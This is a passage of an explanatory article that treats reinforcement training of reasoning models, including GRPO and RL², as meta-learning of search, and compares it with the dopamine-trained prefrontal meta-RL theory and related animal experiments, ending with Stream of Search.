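# Reinforcement training of reasoning models as meta-learning of search and self-correction

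## Two loops of learning, and how a chain of thought can be one of them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, at length before it answers. Developers usually make one by taking a model that already writes fluent text (the base model) and training it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the simplest version, the model receives an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the working. After such training, the working often looks like problem-solving, with the model attempting a solution, checking it, writing "wait", returning to an earlier step and trying again.

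One account of this training describes it as learning in two loops. In the outer loop, training on many problems slowly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. In the inner loop, the model adapts quickly within a single problem. Its weights stay fixed, but each new word depends on all the words already written, including failed attempts. If the account is right, the main product of the outer loop is the inner loop, a fast procedure for getting from an unfamiliar problem to its answer. Researchers call the general idea meta-learning, or meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) when the outer loop uses reinforcement. Neuroscientists have a parallel theory in which dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to be a fast learner.

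### From a reward to a change in the weights

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise the policy's average reward.

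The obstacle is that the reward comes from an outside checker, and nobody can differentiate a checker's verdict with respect to the weights. The policy gradient gets round this. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation by way of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average reward becomes an average over responses that the model itself has written:

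gradient of E[R] = E[R × gradient of log π(y | x)]

Here x is the problem, y the response, R the reward and π the policy. In practice, the training algorithm samples a response, computes the weight change that would make it more likely, and takes a step in that direction proportional to the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, only correct responses change the weights, and they act as examples to imitate. As Davis and Recht remark, the update then looks like ordinary supervised learning, except that the model wrote the examples.

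The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a single reward at the end changes the probability of every token. If a chain of thought contains a false start, a check that finds it and a correction, rewarding the correct final answer makes the whole sequence more likely, including the false start. A model that never produces a correct answer gets no training signal. Davis and Recht state that the base model must sometimes succeed, however sophisticated the policy gradient.

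*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known algorithm of this family for reasoning models. With an outcome reward, GRPO works as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of responses to one problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; take eight here.
2. A checker scores each response 1 or 0. Say two of the eight are right.
3. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages: it subtracts the group's mean (0.25) and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43). Each right response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token carries the advantage of the response it belongs to.
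4. The weights move so that tokens with a positive advantage become likelier and tokens with a negative one less likely. The changed model then writes the next group.

Subtracting the mean makes the score relative: a right answer counts for more on a problem that the model mostly fails. An older algorithm, PPO, gets its point of comparison from a second network, typically about as large as the model, that learns to predict the reward. GRPO reads it off the group and saves the expense. Two brakes keep the steps small. One clips the update when a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. (In *DeepSeekMath* itself the scores came from a learned reward model; the 1-or-0 check is the version that matters for reasoning models.)

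If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem on that step. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often this happens with groups of eight. Easy problems contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per training run, and a set of hard ones to only 2.14. With this kind of training, the model therefore learns least from the problems where a search procedure would be most useful.

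### What the training climbs

Let p be the probability that one sampled response to a given problem is correct. Davis and Recht showed that, when rewards are 1 or 0, several popular algorithms all perform gradient ascent on the average over problems of an increasing function h(p). The algorithms differ only in h, which is p itself for REINFORCE, log p for a method that samples until it finds correct answers and then imitates them, and close to 2 arcsin √p for GRPO.

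The choice of function determines how much an improvement on one problem counts relative to an improvement on another. GRPO weights a small gain in p by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves once in a hundred tries. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that this weighting shifts the emphasis of training towards the easiest and hardest problems but doesn't change the endpoint, where the model solves every problem every time.

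The result holds only for binary rewards, as *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) adds that it describes updates made on fresh samples, whereas GRPO's clipped objective was designed for a different setting. The arcsine also assumes a large group. With a group of eight, the formula of Davis and Recht gives a weight of about 2.6 to a problem that the model almost never solves, while the arcsine implies a weight that approaches infinity.

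The important point for the two-loop account is that h(p) contains no term for searching, checking or revising. A chain of thought that recalls the answer and one that works it out by trial and error count the same if they are right equally often. So if outcome reward produces search, it does so only because search raises p for that model on those problems.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that some of the growth in response length, which many people took as a visible sign of search, may come from how GRPO weights responses. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens receives a quarter of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 1,000.

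### RL² and the two levers

Meta-RL predates reasoning models by years. Ordinary reinforcement learning turns experience into a policy. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines meta-RL as learning the function that turns experience into a policy. This function is itself a learning algorithm, and meta-RL learns it by training on a distribution of tasks.

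*RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the form of meta-learning closest to a language model. It trains a recurrent network, whose internal activity at each moment depends on its activity the moment before. The network receives the inputs a learning algorithm would need: its current observation, its last action, the reward it got, and whether an episode has just ended. It keeps its internal activity across all the episodes of one task and resets it before the next task. The outer loop, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. Because the right behaviour differs from task to task, the network has to use its own history to do well.

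A toy example with two levers shows the gain. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and a coin toss before each task decides which is which. Each task lasts ten pulls. A policy that always pulls the left lever collects 10 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, for an average of 5, and pulling at random also averages 5. A policy that remembers the result of its first pull can stay with that lever if it gave a reward and switch if it didn't. This policy averages 0.5 on the first pull and gets 1 on each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.5. No policy can average more, because nothing distinguishes the levers before the first pull.

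The better policy has the same weights on every task, and only its memory of one pull differs. The coin toss is also essential, because if the left lever had given the reward on every training task, the outer loop could have produced a policy that always pulls left and scores a perfect 10 without an inner loop.

Duan and colleagues tested a harder version, in which each lever pays with its own unknown probability. With five levers and ten pulls, random choice earned 5.0 and the trained network earned 6.7, matching the best hand-designed algorithm. Someone who knew the best lever in advance would average about 8.3. With fifty levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the 463.7 earned by the Gittins index, a classical method. The same kind of network caught up when they trained it to imitate the Gittins choices, so it was able to implement the better procedure, but reinforcement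 in the outer loop had not produced it.

According to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the inner loop's learned algorithm runs in the network's activity and keeps learning after training ends, with the weights frozen. It may also work on quite different principles from the algorithm that trained it.

### A problem as a task

*Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem* (Setlur, Qu and colleagues, January 2025) applies this scheme to reasoning models. Each problem is a separate task. The starting state is the text of the problem, and each token is an action that only adds itself to the text. All problems share these rules but differ in their reward functions. Each problem's function returns 1 for its correct answer, and the model is not given that function. The tokens are grouped into episodes, such as an attempt, a verification, or a revision.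 The model is a policy that depends on its own history, and it has a limited token budget in which to make that history useful.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, later made the scheme formal. They treat the earlier episodes as training data for the later ones, all of it inside one context, and measure the result by cumulative regret, the shortfall against the best possible policy added up over the episodes. Side by side with the levers, the mapping looks like this:

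| | Two levers | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One toss of the coin | One problem |
| Step of the inner loop | One pull | One episode of the chain of thought |
| Memory | The network's internal activity | The text written so far |
| Feedback before the task ends | The payoff of each pull | None |
| What the outer loop rewards | The total over ten pulls | The final answer |

One objection to treating this training as meta-RL is that a mathematics problem leaves the model nothing to find out about its task. Beck and colleagues distinguish meta-RL from multi-task reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a full description of its task. A well-posed problem seems to be such a description, so training on many problems would be multi-task RL.

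Setlur and colleagues answer with an idea from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), in which Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can follow a map that unambiguously shows the otter enclosure, or it can peek through the window of every habitat, which works 95 per cent of the time. In the zoos it trained on, following the map is always better, because the robot has learnt those maps perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and it should peek if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly. The map fully specifies where the otters are, but a robot with limited training cannot read it reliably, so for that robot their location is effectively unknown.

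Ghosh and colleagues also tested this experimentally. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a small picture, guessing until it was right and losing a point for each miss. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed label per picture, so when it was wrong on a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label forever. A variant that tried labels from most to least confident scored the same on the training pictures and much better on new ones.

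I think this defence succeeds as far as it goes.

A fully stated problem can still be unknown, in the relevant sense, to a model that cannot yet solve it. But the clothing agent received feedback from its environment after every wrong guess, and a reasoning model has no such feedback.

### Where new information can come from

In RL², the outer loop uses reward to update the weights, and the inner loop receives it as an input showing how the last action went. The lever example shows that these two uses can be separated. Suppose only the tenth pull counts towards the score but the network still sees every payoff. A fixed choice now averages 0.5 and the remembering policy gets 1, so memory is as valuable as before. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed a method of this kind, E-RL², which sets the rewards of exploratory episodes to zero in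 the weight update but still gives them to the network as input. If instead all ten pulls count but the network can't see the payoffs, memory doesn't help, and no policy averages more than 5.

Outcome reward scores a reasoning model only on its last step, as in E-RL². The model also sees no reward during its chain of thought, so unless it can call a tool or consult some other outside source, anything new it learns about the problem has to come from its own computation.

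That would not work for the levers, because thinking cannot reveal a random payoff. A mathematics problem is different because its answer follows from its statement. A model asked for a factor of 8,051 may not see one at a glance, but it can try 79, find a remainder, and then try 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. The division provides the feedback that the payoff provided for the levers, but it is only as reliable as the model's arithmetic. If the model makes an error and accepts 79, it has received false feedback, and no one is there to correct it.

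Setlur and colleagues say that the text so far should carry more and more information about the correct answer as it grows. This makes sense only for a reader with limited computing power. In Shannon's information theory, which sets no such limit, the statement of a problem with one determinate answer already fixes that answer, so further text cannot add information about it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information for readers with limited computing power, in which computation alone can create usable information, much as mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms they already had. The paper does not analyse chains of thought, but its theory resolves the apparent contradiction.

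A given model's computation may not be useful. Setlur and colleagues say that for it to help when the model is its own only critic, the model must be better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference known as the verification-generation gap. They concede that if the episodes yield no information, the scheme becomes standard reinforcement learning with a larger compute budget.

### A definition and an empirical claim

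"The chain of thought is an inner loop" can mean two things. The first follows from Beck and colleagues' observation that an inner loop and the policy it produces can be treated as a single policy that depends on history. Every standard language model is such a policy, because it conditions each token on the tokens before it. By this definition, the base model has an inner loop before any reinforcement training, and so does a model that recites a memorised solution. Because the statement is true of these models by definition, no experiment could count against it, and it can't explain what training did.

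The empirical claim is that training produced a procedure in which earlier attempts improve later ones, and that the procedure carries over to problems outside the training set. This could easily be false, since a model might write "let me check" and then approve what it had written. It might also know the training problems so well that it never needed to search, like the lever-puller who was always rewarded for pulling left. Setlur and colleagues list this among their open questions. They say meta-learning needs tasks ambiguous enough for experience to help, and they knew of no systematic way to guarantee that, except perhaps using so many problems that the model cannot memorise them.

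Their proposal was also more advice about how to train than a finding about existing models. They expected that rewarding only the final answer would work poorly, because one bit of feedback at the end of a long trajectory is very little to learn from, and they favoured extra rewards along the way. So the mapping alone gives no reason to expect outcome reward to produce a good inner loop. Beck and colleagues also warn that the procedures RL² learns may generalise poorly beyond its training tasks.

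In a later essay, Setlur and Kumar ask which of two effects 1-or-0 reward has. It may merely sharpen the base model, raising the probability of solutions the model already produced occasionally. Or it may teach the model to chain skills it has, such as solving a subproblem, checking a step and revising a plan, into sequences the base model would hardly ever write. They think sharpening explains most of the gains when training uses a narrow set of problems and a token budget under about 8,000, and that chaining can become the main effect when the base model is better at checking solutions than at producing them. A sharpened model should solve few problems that the base model could not solve with enough independent samples, whereas a model with a working search procedure should solve harder problems when given a larger token budget than it had in training.

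## A prefrontal network trained by dopamine

In the standard account of how animals learn from reward, neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in brief bursts whose size appears to track the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. For example, a monkey's dopamine neurons fire more when it gets juice it didn't expect and less when juice it expected doesn't arrive. On this account, the signal changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, chiefly in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. This makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Researchers call this learning model-free because it attaches value directly to actions without representing how they bring about their results. A model-based learner has such a representation and uses it to work out what to do.

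*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) starts from findings that fit this account badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, encode the recent history of actions and rewards as well as the expected value of each option. These are the quantities a reinforcement learner needs, so the brain seems to have two complete reinforcement learning systems, a dopamine system that works by changing synapses and a prefrontal one that works through neural activity. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of how an experiment is structured. A purely model-free system should lack that knowledge, yet earlier theories assigned model-free learning to dopamine and model-based learning to the prefrontal cortex. Wang and colleagues propose that the dopamine system creates the prefrontal learning system.

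### Three premises and their consequence

The theory rests on three premises, all of which other researchers had already proposed. The first is that the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with connected parts of the thalamus and the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum), and that this network receives information about what the animal perceives and about its latest actions and rewards. The second is that dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which trains the network's synapses by a model-free procedure. The third is that the environment poses a series of related tasks, so the animal must keep working out which one it currently faces.

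Wang and colleagues claim that these conditions together are enough for meta-learning. Over many tasks, dopamine tunes the network's connections until the network's activity carries out its own reinforcement learning algorithm. This algorithm explores, keeps an estimate of value and adjusts its choices from trial to trial. Wang and colleagues cite RL² as a precursor, and in its terms the slow synaptic change is the outer loop and the network's activity is the inner loop. The inner algorithm can exploit regularities in the tasks that the outer one cannot represent.

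### The model network and the test with frozen weights

The model is small, with 48 recurrent units in most of the simulations. Like the RL² network, it receives the current observation, its last action and the resulting reward at each step. It outputs a probability for each available action and a value estimate V, which predicts future reward from the current situation. The units are long short-term memory units, which carry their state forward by default and have learned gates that control what they take in, discard or output.

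The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, uses the value estimates to compute a prediction error, which stands for dopamine:

δ = r + γ V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward and γ, usually 0.9, discounts later rewards. The error can be positive before any reward arrives. If a cue raises the value estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, δ is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. For training, the algorithm adds up rewards over a longer run of steps before it subtracts the value estimate. It then updates the weights with a policy gradient that uses this error in place of the raw reward. The same error corrects the value estimate. Another term in the objective encourages randomness in the choices, which keeps them from becoming fixed too early.

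As in RL², the network's activity is reset at the start of each task. After training, Wang and colleagues fixed all the weights and gave the network further tasks, so any improvement between the first and last trials of a task had to come from the network's activity.

Wang and colleagues first ran this test on a two-armed bandit, where each lever has a separate, unknown payoff probability. Over 100 trials the network tried both levers and gradually settled on the richer one, taking longer when the two probabilities were close. Its cumulative regret was comparable to that of the Gittins index and other standard bandit algorithms. They then trained a network on tasks where the two probabilities always added up to 1, so every payoff from one lever also gave information about the other. This network found the better lever faster than the one trained on independent levers, which shows that the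 outer loop had fitted the inner algorithm to the structure of its tasks.

In a summary on DeepMind's website, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) concluded from the frozen-weights test that dopamine-like reward also conveys information about tasks and their rules. This goes slightly further than the test, which shows that the network uses reward as information. In most of the simulations, the reward input was separate from the prediction error, and the paper itself notes that the taste of juice could serve the same purpose as that input.

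### What the simulations reproduced

The six main simulations repeat experiments others had done on animals or people. In one, based on work with monkeys, the longer a monkey went without choosing a target, the more likely that target was to give juice. With a base probability p₀ and n trials since the last choice of that target, the probability was 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹, so a target with a base probability of 0.1 that had gone unchosen for four trials gave juice 41 per cent of the time. A good strategy is to sample each target in proportion to what it yields. Monkeys do this, and so did the network, even at base probabilities that Wang and colleagues had excluded from its training.

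Units in the network also encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of the choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do. This similarity is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because the network receives the last action and reward as inputs and is trained to produce the value.

Another simulation examined the speed of learning. People who choose between two options adjust faster to recent results when the payoffs fluctuate than when they hold steady. The network did the same with its weights fixed, and about 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Wang and colleagues stress that the learning rates they measured in its behaviour were orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. But the two rates measure different things, since the first is how far a value estimate moves after a result and the second is the size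 of a step in the weights. It matters more for the theory that the network adjusted its behavioural learning rate without the special-purpose mechanisms earlier models had used to explain such changes.

In 1949 Harry Harlow introduced the phrase "learning to learn" to psychology in a report of an experiment with monkeys. A monkey saw two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and chose between them six times while their left and right positions changed at random. Then two new objects replaced them. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After long practice they needed only one trial with a new pair, because they could use its result to choose correctly on the other five.

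Wang and colleagues rebuilt this task with photographs on a simulated screen, and the network had to turn its gaze towards the picture it chose. They froze its weights and tested it on photographs it had never seen. It performed at chance on the first trial with each pair and almost perfectly from the second onwards. It did equally well when trained on a variant in which the wrong picture changed on every trial.

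The training was much less like Harlow's. Only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves average those 14. Those networks needed about 100,000 tasks on each of 32 parallel training threads, whereas Harlow's monkey data end at 312 pairs of objects. Much of the early training went into skills a monkey already has, such as processing images and keeping its gaze on the screen. Even allowing for this, the simulation explains the form of the learned behaviour much better than how quickly an animal acquires it.

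The two-step task separates model-free from model-based choice. On every trial, the subject chooses between two actions, A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 with probability 0.8 and to S2 otherwise, and A2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these reward probabilities occasionally swap.

Suppose that the subject chooses A1, lands in S2 by an uncommon transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits the action it took and repeats A1. A model-based learner takes into account that S2 seems to be the good state and that A2 is the usual way there, so it switches. The tendencies for the next choice are:

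| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Uncommon transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Uncommon transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 tasks of 100 trials each, then froze its weights. Its choices followed the model-based pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Its prediction errors also followed that pattern. The errors of an explicit model-based planner accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the network's errors, and the part of a model-free learner's errors unrelated to the planner's accounted for almost none. The network matches people less closely, because the human subjects in the brain-imaging study on which this simulation was based were not purely model-based.

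The pattern doesn't prove that the network plans, either. An agent could infer from recent rewards which state is currently good, and have a fixed habit of choosing A1 when the good state is S1 and A2 when it is S2. That agent would make the same choices without considering where an action leads.

**Dopamine responses can reflect inference.** In an experiment with monkeys, only one of two targets gave juice, and the roles reversed from time to time. After a monkey experienced the reversal at one target, its dopamine response to the other also changed, before it had tried that target again. Prediction errors in the trained network showed the same effect. The model calculates these errors using expected values from the recurrent network, so what the network has learned about reversals also affects the dopamine signal. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* supports a more general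 explanation. Its dopamine recordings from mice fit prediction errors computed on belief states, which are an animal's estimates of the hidden state of its environment. This explanation requires the brain to infer hidden states but doesn't explain how it learned to do so.

In the last simulation, Wang and colleagues gave dopamine a second role by feeding the network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. They then imitated an experiment in which rats chose between a small certain reward and a large risky one while researchers blocked or triggered dopamine. Blocking dopamine when a lever delivered a reward had made the rats choose that lever less, and triggering it when the risky lever gave no reward had made them choose that lever more. The altered network reproduced both effects with frozen weights. In the simulation, the artificial signal changed choices by giving the inner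 loop false information about what had just happened, whereas the usual interpretation of the rat results is that the signal changed synapses.

Wang and colleagues looked for qualitative effects throughout and did not tune the model to fit the animals' data. In most simulations, they also treated the prefrontal cortex as a single network without regional specialisation. The simulations show that their three premises are sufficient to produce these effects. Experiments on animals are needed to determine whether a brain produces them in the same way. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends this type of model to a network that learns which computations to perform.

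### Blocking synaptic change in mice

If the theory is right, blocking synaptic change in the prefrontal network should impair the slow learning across many tasks but spare the fast learning within each one. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this prediction in mice. The orbitofrontal cortex is a region of the prefrontal cortex where neurons encode value. On each trial, a mouse licked one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to give water (probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.525 and 0.175), and the probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice came to favour the side that had given water more often in recent trials.

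Hattori and colleagues also trained deep networks on this problem, updating the weights only between sessions of 500 trials. They used recurrent units without gates, so the networks could retain past rewards only through recurrent activity. The networks learned to follow recent rewards, as the mice did. Unlike the mice, they also learned to alternate sides, which helps because water stays at a spout until an animal collects it.

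Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex by inhibiting CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen synapses. Their inhibitor works only under light, which they shone for three seconds after every choice through 30 training sessions. It prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier changes intact. The five treated mice did as well as five controls for the first five days, then fell behind, choosing the better side less often and relying less on the history of rewards.

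Five other mice learned the task without interference and received the same treatment on alternate sessions only after they had become experts. The treatment made no detectable difference to their choices. Blocking this form of plasticity therefore impaired learning across sessions but left learning from trial to trial intact.

The fast learning required activity in the same region. Hattori and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of expert mice before the next choice on about 13 per cent of trials. On those trials, past rewards largely stopped influencing the mice's choices, and the mice fell back on a habitual preference for one side. Recordings from the same neurons over weeks showed that their encoding of value changed a great deal early in training and then settled, as the behaviour did.

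This is close to a direct test of the two-loop theory, and it counts against any account in which a single CaMKII-dependent process in the orbitofrontal cortex does both the fast and the slow learning. However, silencing affected only the next decision, and reliance on reward history largely returned on later trials. If activity in the orbitofrontal cortex had been the only store of that history, silencing should have erased much of it, so other regions probably hold some of the memory. Hattori and colleagues also expect other regions to help maintain and update values, and they could not rule out short-term plasticity that doesn't depend on CaMKII. Rapid synaptic change therefore remains an alternative to accounts based on activity alone. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* includes a model of each kind for the same reversal-learning task.

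The experiment also leaves the premise about dopamine untested, because it interfered with plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex without manipulating dopamine. Slow synaptic learning in the cortex driven by some other signal would give the same results.

### Recordings from rats as they learn a rule

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, tracked changes in the inner loop. They recorded between 70 and 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. The rats first learned to find the patch with the best odds of reward, and the best patch changed from time to time. Sun and colleagues then added a rule that the odds at a port fell each time the rat came back to it without leaving the patch, and recovered when the rat went to a different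 patch.

A learner that averages recent results will stay in a patch as long as it keeps getting rewards there. The rats did this on the first day with the rule. By days five to seven, they often left a patch straight after a reward, and some visited a poorer patch once and then returned to the best one, even if the poorer one had just rewarded them. They still used past rewards to judge which patch was best, but no longer treated the latest reward as a reason to stay.

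Sun and colleagues used the neural activity to decode the value of switching patches. Early in learning, this value fell after a reward, but late in learning it rose after the first reward in a new patch, as the rule implies, because that patch was about to run down. In three of the four rats, the value also fell more sharply late in learning when the rat entered a new patch, before it knew whether the visit would bring a reward. On average, single neurons encoded value equally strongly throughout this period, so the change was in the pattern of activity across the population.

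These results fit the theory's claim that slow learning reshapes a fast procedure carried out by neural activity. But they are less specific evidence for it than the mouse experiment, because Sun and colleagues only observed the activity. They acknowledge that they did not probe synapses, and their recordings don't show what signal drove the change. Any theory in which the prefrontal cortex gradually learns the rules of an environment would predict much the same results.

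### When extra dopamine leaves the next choice unchanged

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, recorded and manipulated dopamine in mice highly trained on a version of the two-step task. One second-stage port usually gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. These odds reversed in blocks, and in some neutral blocks both ports were at 50 per cent. A mouse could therefore treat the task as one hidden fact, namely which port was currently better.

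The dopamine recordings, unlike the choices alone, showed whether the mice inferred that the two ports' odds were linked or valued the ports separately and planned with those values. A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response to the other if the mouse reached it on the next trial. This reduction is expected in an animal that knows the odds are linked, but not in a learner that values each port separately. Wang and colleagues had simulated this effect for monkeys, and it fits their theory and belief-state accounts equally well.

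Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then triggered dopamine neurons with light on a quarter of the trials. A burst just after the first choice made the mouse slightly more likely to repeat that choice. A burst when the mouse learned the outcome had no significant effect on the next choice, even though natural dopamine responses were largest at that moment. Inhibiting the neurons had no effect on choices either. Both manipulations could still affect behaviour, since the same mice would poke a port to get the stimulation and avoided an action that led to inhibition. A Bayes factor of 0.048 favoured no effect over the hypothesis that stimulation at the outcome acts like a reward.

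This result is a problem for the standard account, in which a reward affects the next choice through the dopamine response it produces. The result is compatible with the basic theory of Wang and colleagues, in which the inner loop may receive information about a reward through the senses. It fits much less well with their variant in which the prediction error itself informs the inner loop, because an artificial dopamine burst at the outcome should then have had the same effect as a better outcome and changed the next choice.

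Blanco-Pozo and colleagues explain their data with a different network, which also learns slowly through its weights and adapts quickly through its activity. A recurrent part, representing the prefrontal cortex, learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. A second, non-recurrent part represents the basal ganglia and learns by reinforcement which action suits each situation. Only this second part learns from dopamine. With the weights fixed, the recurrent part tracked which port was good and the model chose accordingly. Simulated dopamine affected the next choice when delivered after the first-step choice, but not when delivered at the outcome. Dopamine reinforces the action just taken in the situation where it was taken. At the outcome, that action is a poke at the reward port, so reinforcing it doesn't affect the next choice between left and right.

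Blanco-Pozo and colleagues describe their model as related to that of Wang and colleagues. In both models an outer loop shapes a fast inner one, but reward prediction errors train the cortex in Wang's model, while errors in predicting observations train it in Blanco-Pozo's. The mice in Blanco-Pozo's experiment were already experts, so it provides little evidence about what had trained them.

The predictions that Wang and colleagues made in 2018 don't easily separate the two models. They predicted that inactivating the prefrontal cortex should remove knowledge of task structure from dopamine signals, but that knowledge comes from the cortex in both models. They also predicted that disturbing dopamine during initial training should interfere with the emergence of model-based behaviour. That could happen in the rival model too, because its basal ganglia would not learn which action to choose.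 The models differ in how disturbing dopamine during training should affect cortical activity. If the cortex learns by predicting observations, its activity should still come to track which port is good, even though the animal fails to act on it, whereas this activity should fail to develop if dopamine trains the cortex.

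## Search and self-correction taught on purpose: Stream of Search, SCoRe and MR-Search

The recurrent networks in the RL² paper and the prefrontal model learned an inner loop from reward alone. Some designers of language models have built more guidance into training. Stream of Search trains a model on searches written out as text, SCoRe rewards a model for improving on its own first answer, and MR-Search rewards an agent over a series of attempts at one question. The first two date from 2024 and use models that are now several generations old, but they still matter because they document how an inner loop can fail to form even when designers aim for it.

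### Searches written out as text

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, observed that the text used to train language models rarely shows a mistake and the recovery from it, because most text records only the outcome of a decision. They ran their test on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, the player can compute 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

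That solution takes three steps, but searching for a solution takes many more. Gandhi and colleagues print a search for these numbers in which a program tries 74 − 44 = 30 and four other openings, noting which numbers each one leaves. It then returns to the first opening and tries five continuations, one of which leaves 30 and 12. Subtracting 12 from 30 gives the target, but the program examines every branch at one depth before going deeper, so it turns to the other openings first.

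Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches with twelve simple strategies, and only about 57 per cent reached the target. They trained a 250-million-parameter network from scratch on the full text of the searches, including the failures, and an identical network on the optimal solutions to the same problems. On new sets of numbers, the network trained on searches solved 51.27 per cent of problems and the other solved 25.73 per cent, although the search data contained only 285,000 correct solutions and the other network's data contained 500,000.

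The comparison doesn't hold the amount of output equal. An answer counts as correct if a valid solution appears anywhere in the text, so the network that searches gets many tries and the other gets one. Countdown also has a very large verification-generation gap, because a model that can subtract can check whether it has reached 18. But the network had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of unexplored branches, which the programs do automatically. It made about two arithmetic errors per search, and its accuracy was slightly below the programs' average.

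Up to this point, the outer loop only imitates other searchers. Gandhi and colleagues then let the network learn from its own results in two ways. The first, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), has the network write many searches and then trains it on the ones that succeed. Three rounds added about 5 points. The second, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewarded correct and short searches, added about 6.

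Stream of Search tested whether the improved networks could go beyond the twelve search strategies they had learned from, using 10,000 training problems whose original search had failed and another 10,000 that none of the twelve strategies could solve. The networks solved about 36 per cent of the first set and 4 per cent of the second. The result on the second set is better evidence of new ways of searching, because another of the twelve strategies might have solved many problems in the first.

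A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), changes the training text by placing each step of an optimal solution after a failed search for that step, so the right move appears in the kind of context where the model would have to find it. Both methods need existing searches or optimal solutions to start from. Gandhi and colleagues concede that for many problems nobody can write a search program, and they leave open how well a skill learned on Countdown would transfer to other problems.

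### The search that textbooks leave out

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) extends the complaint about missing mistakes to mathematics in general. Textbook solutions to routine school algebra problems also show how to find those solutions, but solutions to hard problems usually leave out the work that led to them.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. Contestants had to show that, for some starting line, every point becomes the pivot infinitely often. The proof is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge. It begins with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, but a reader can't see why that helps until the argument is nearly over. Only a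 handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools that don't work on it, and the published solutions hardly mention those failed attempts.

Xiang and colleagues write the true process as:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

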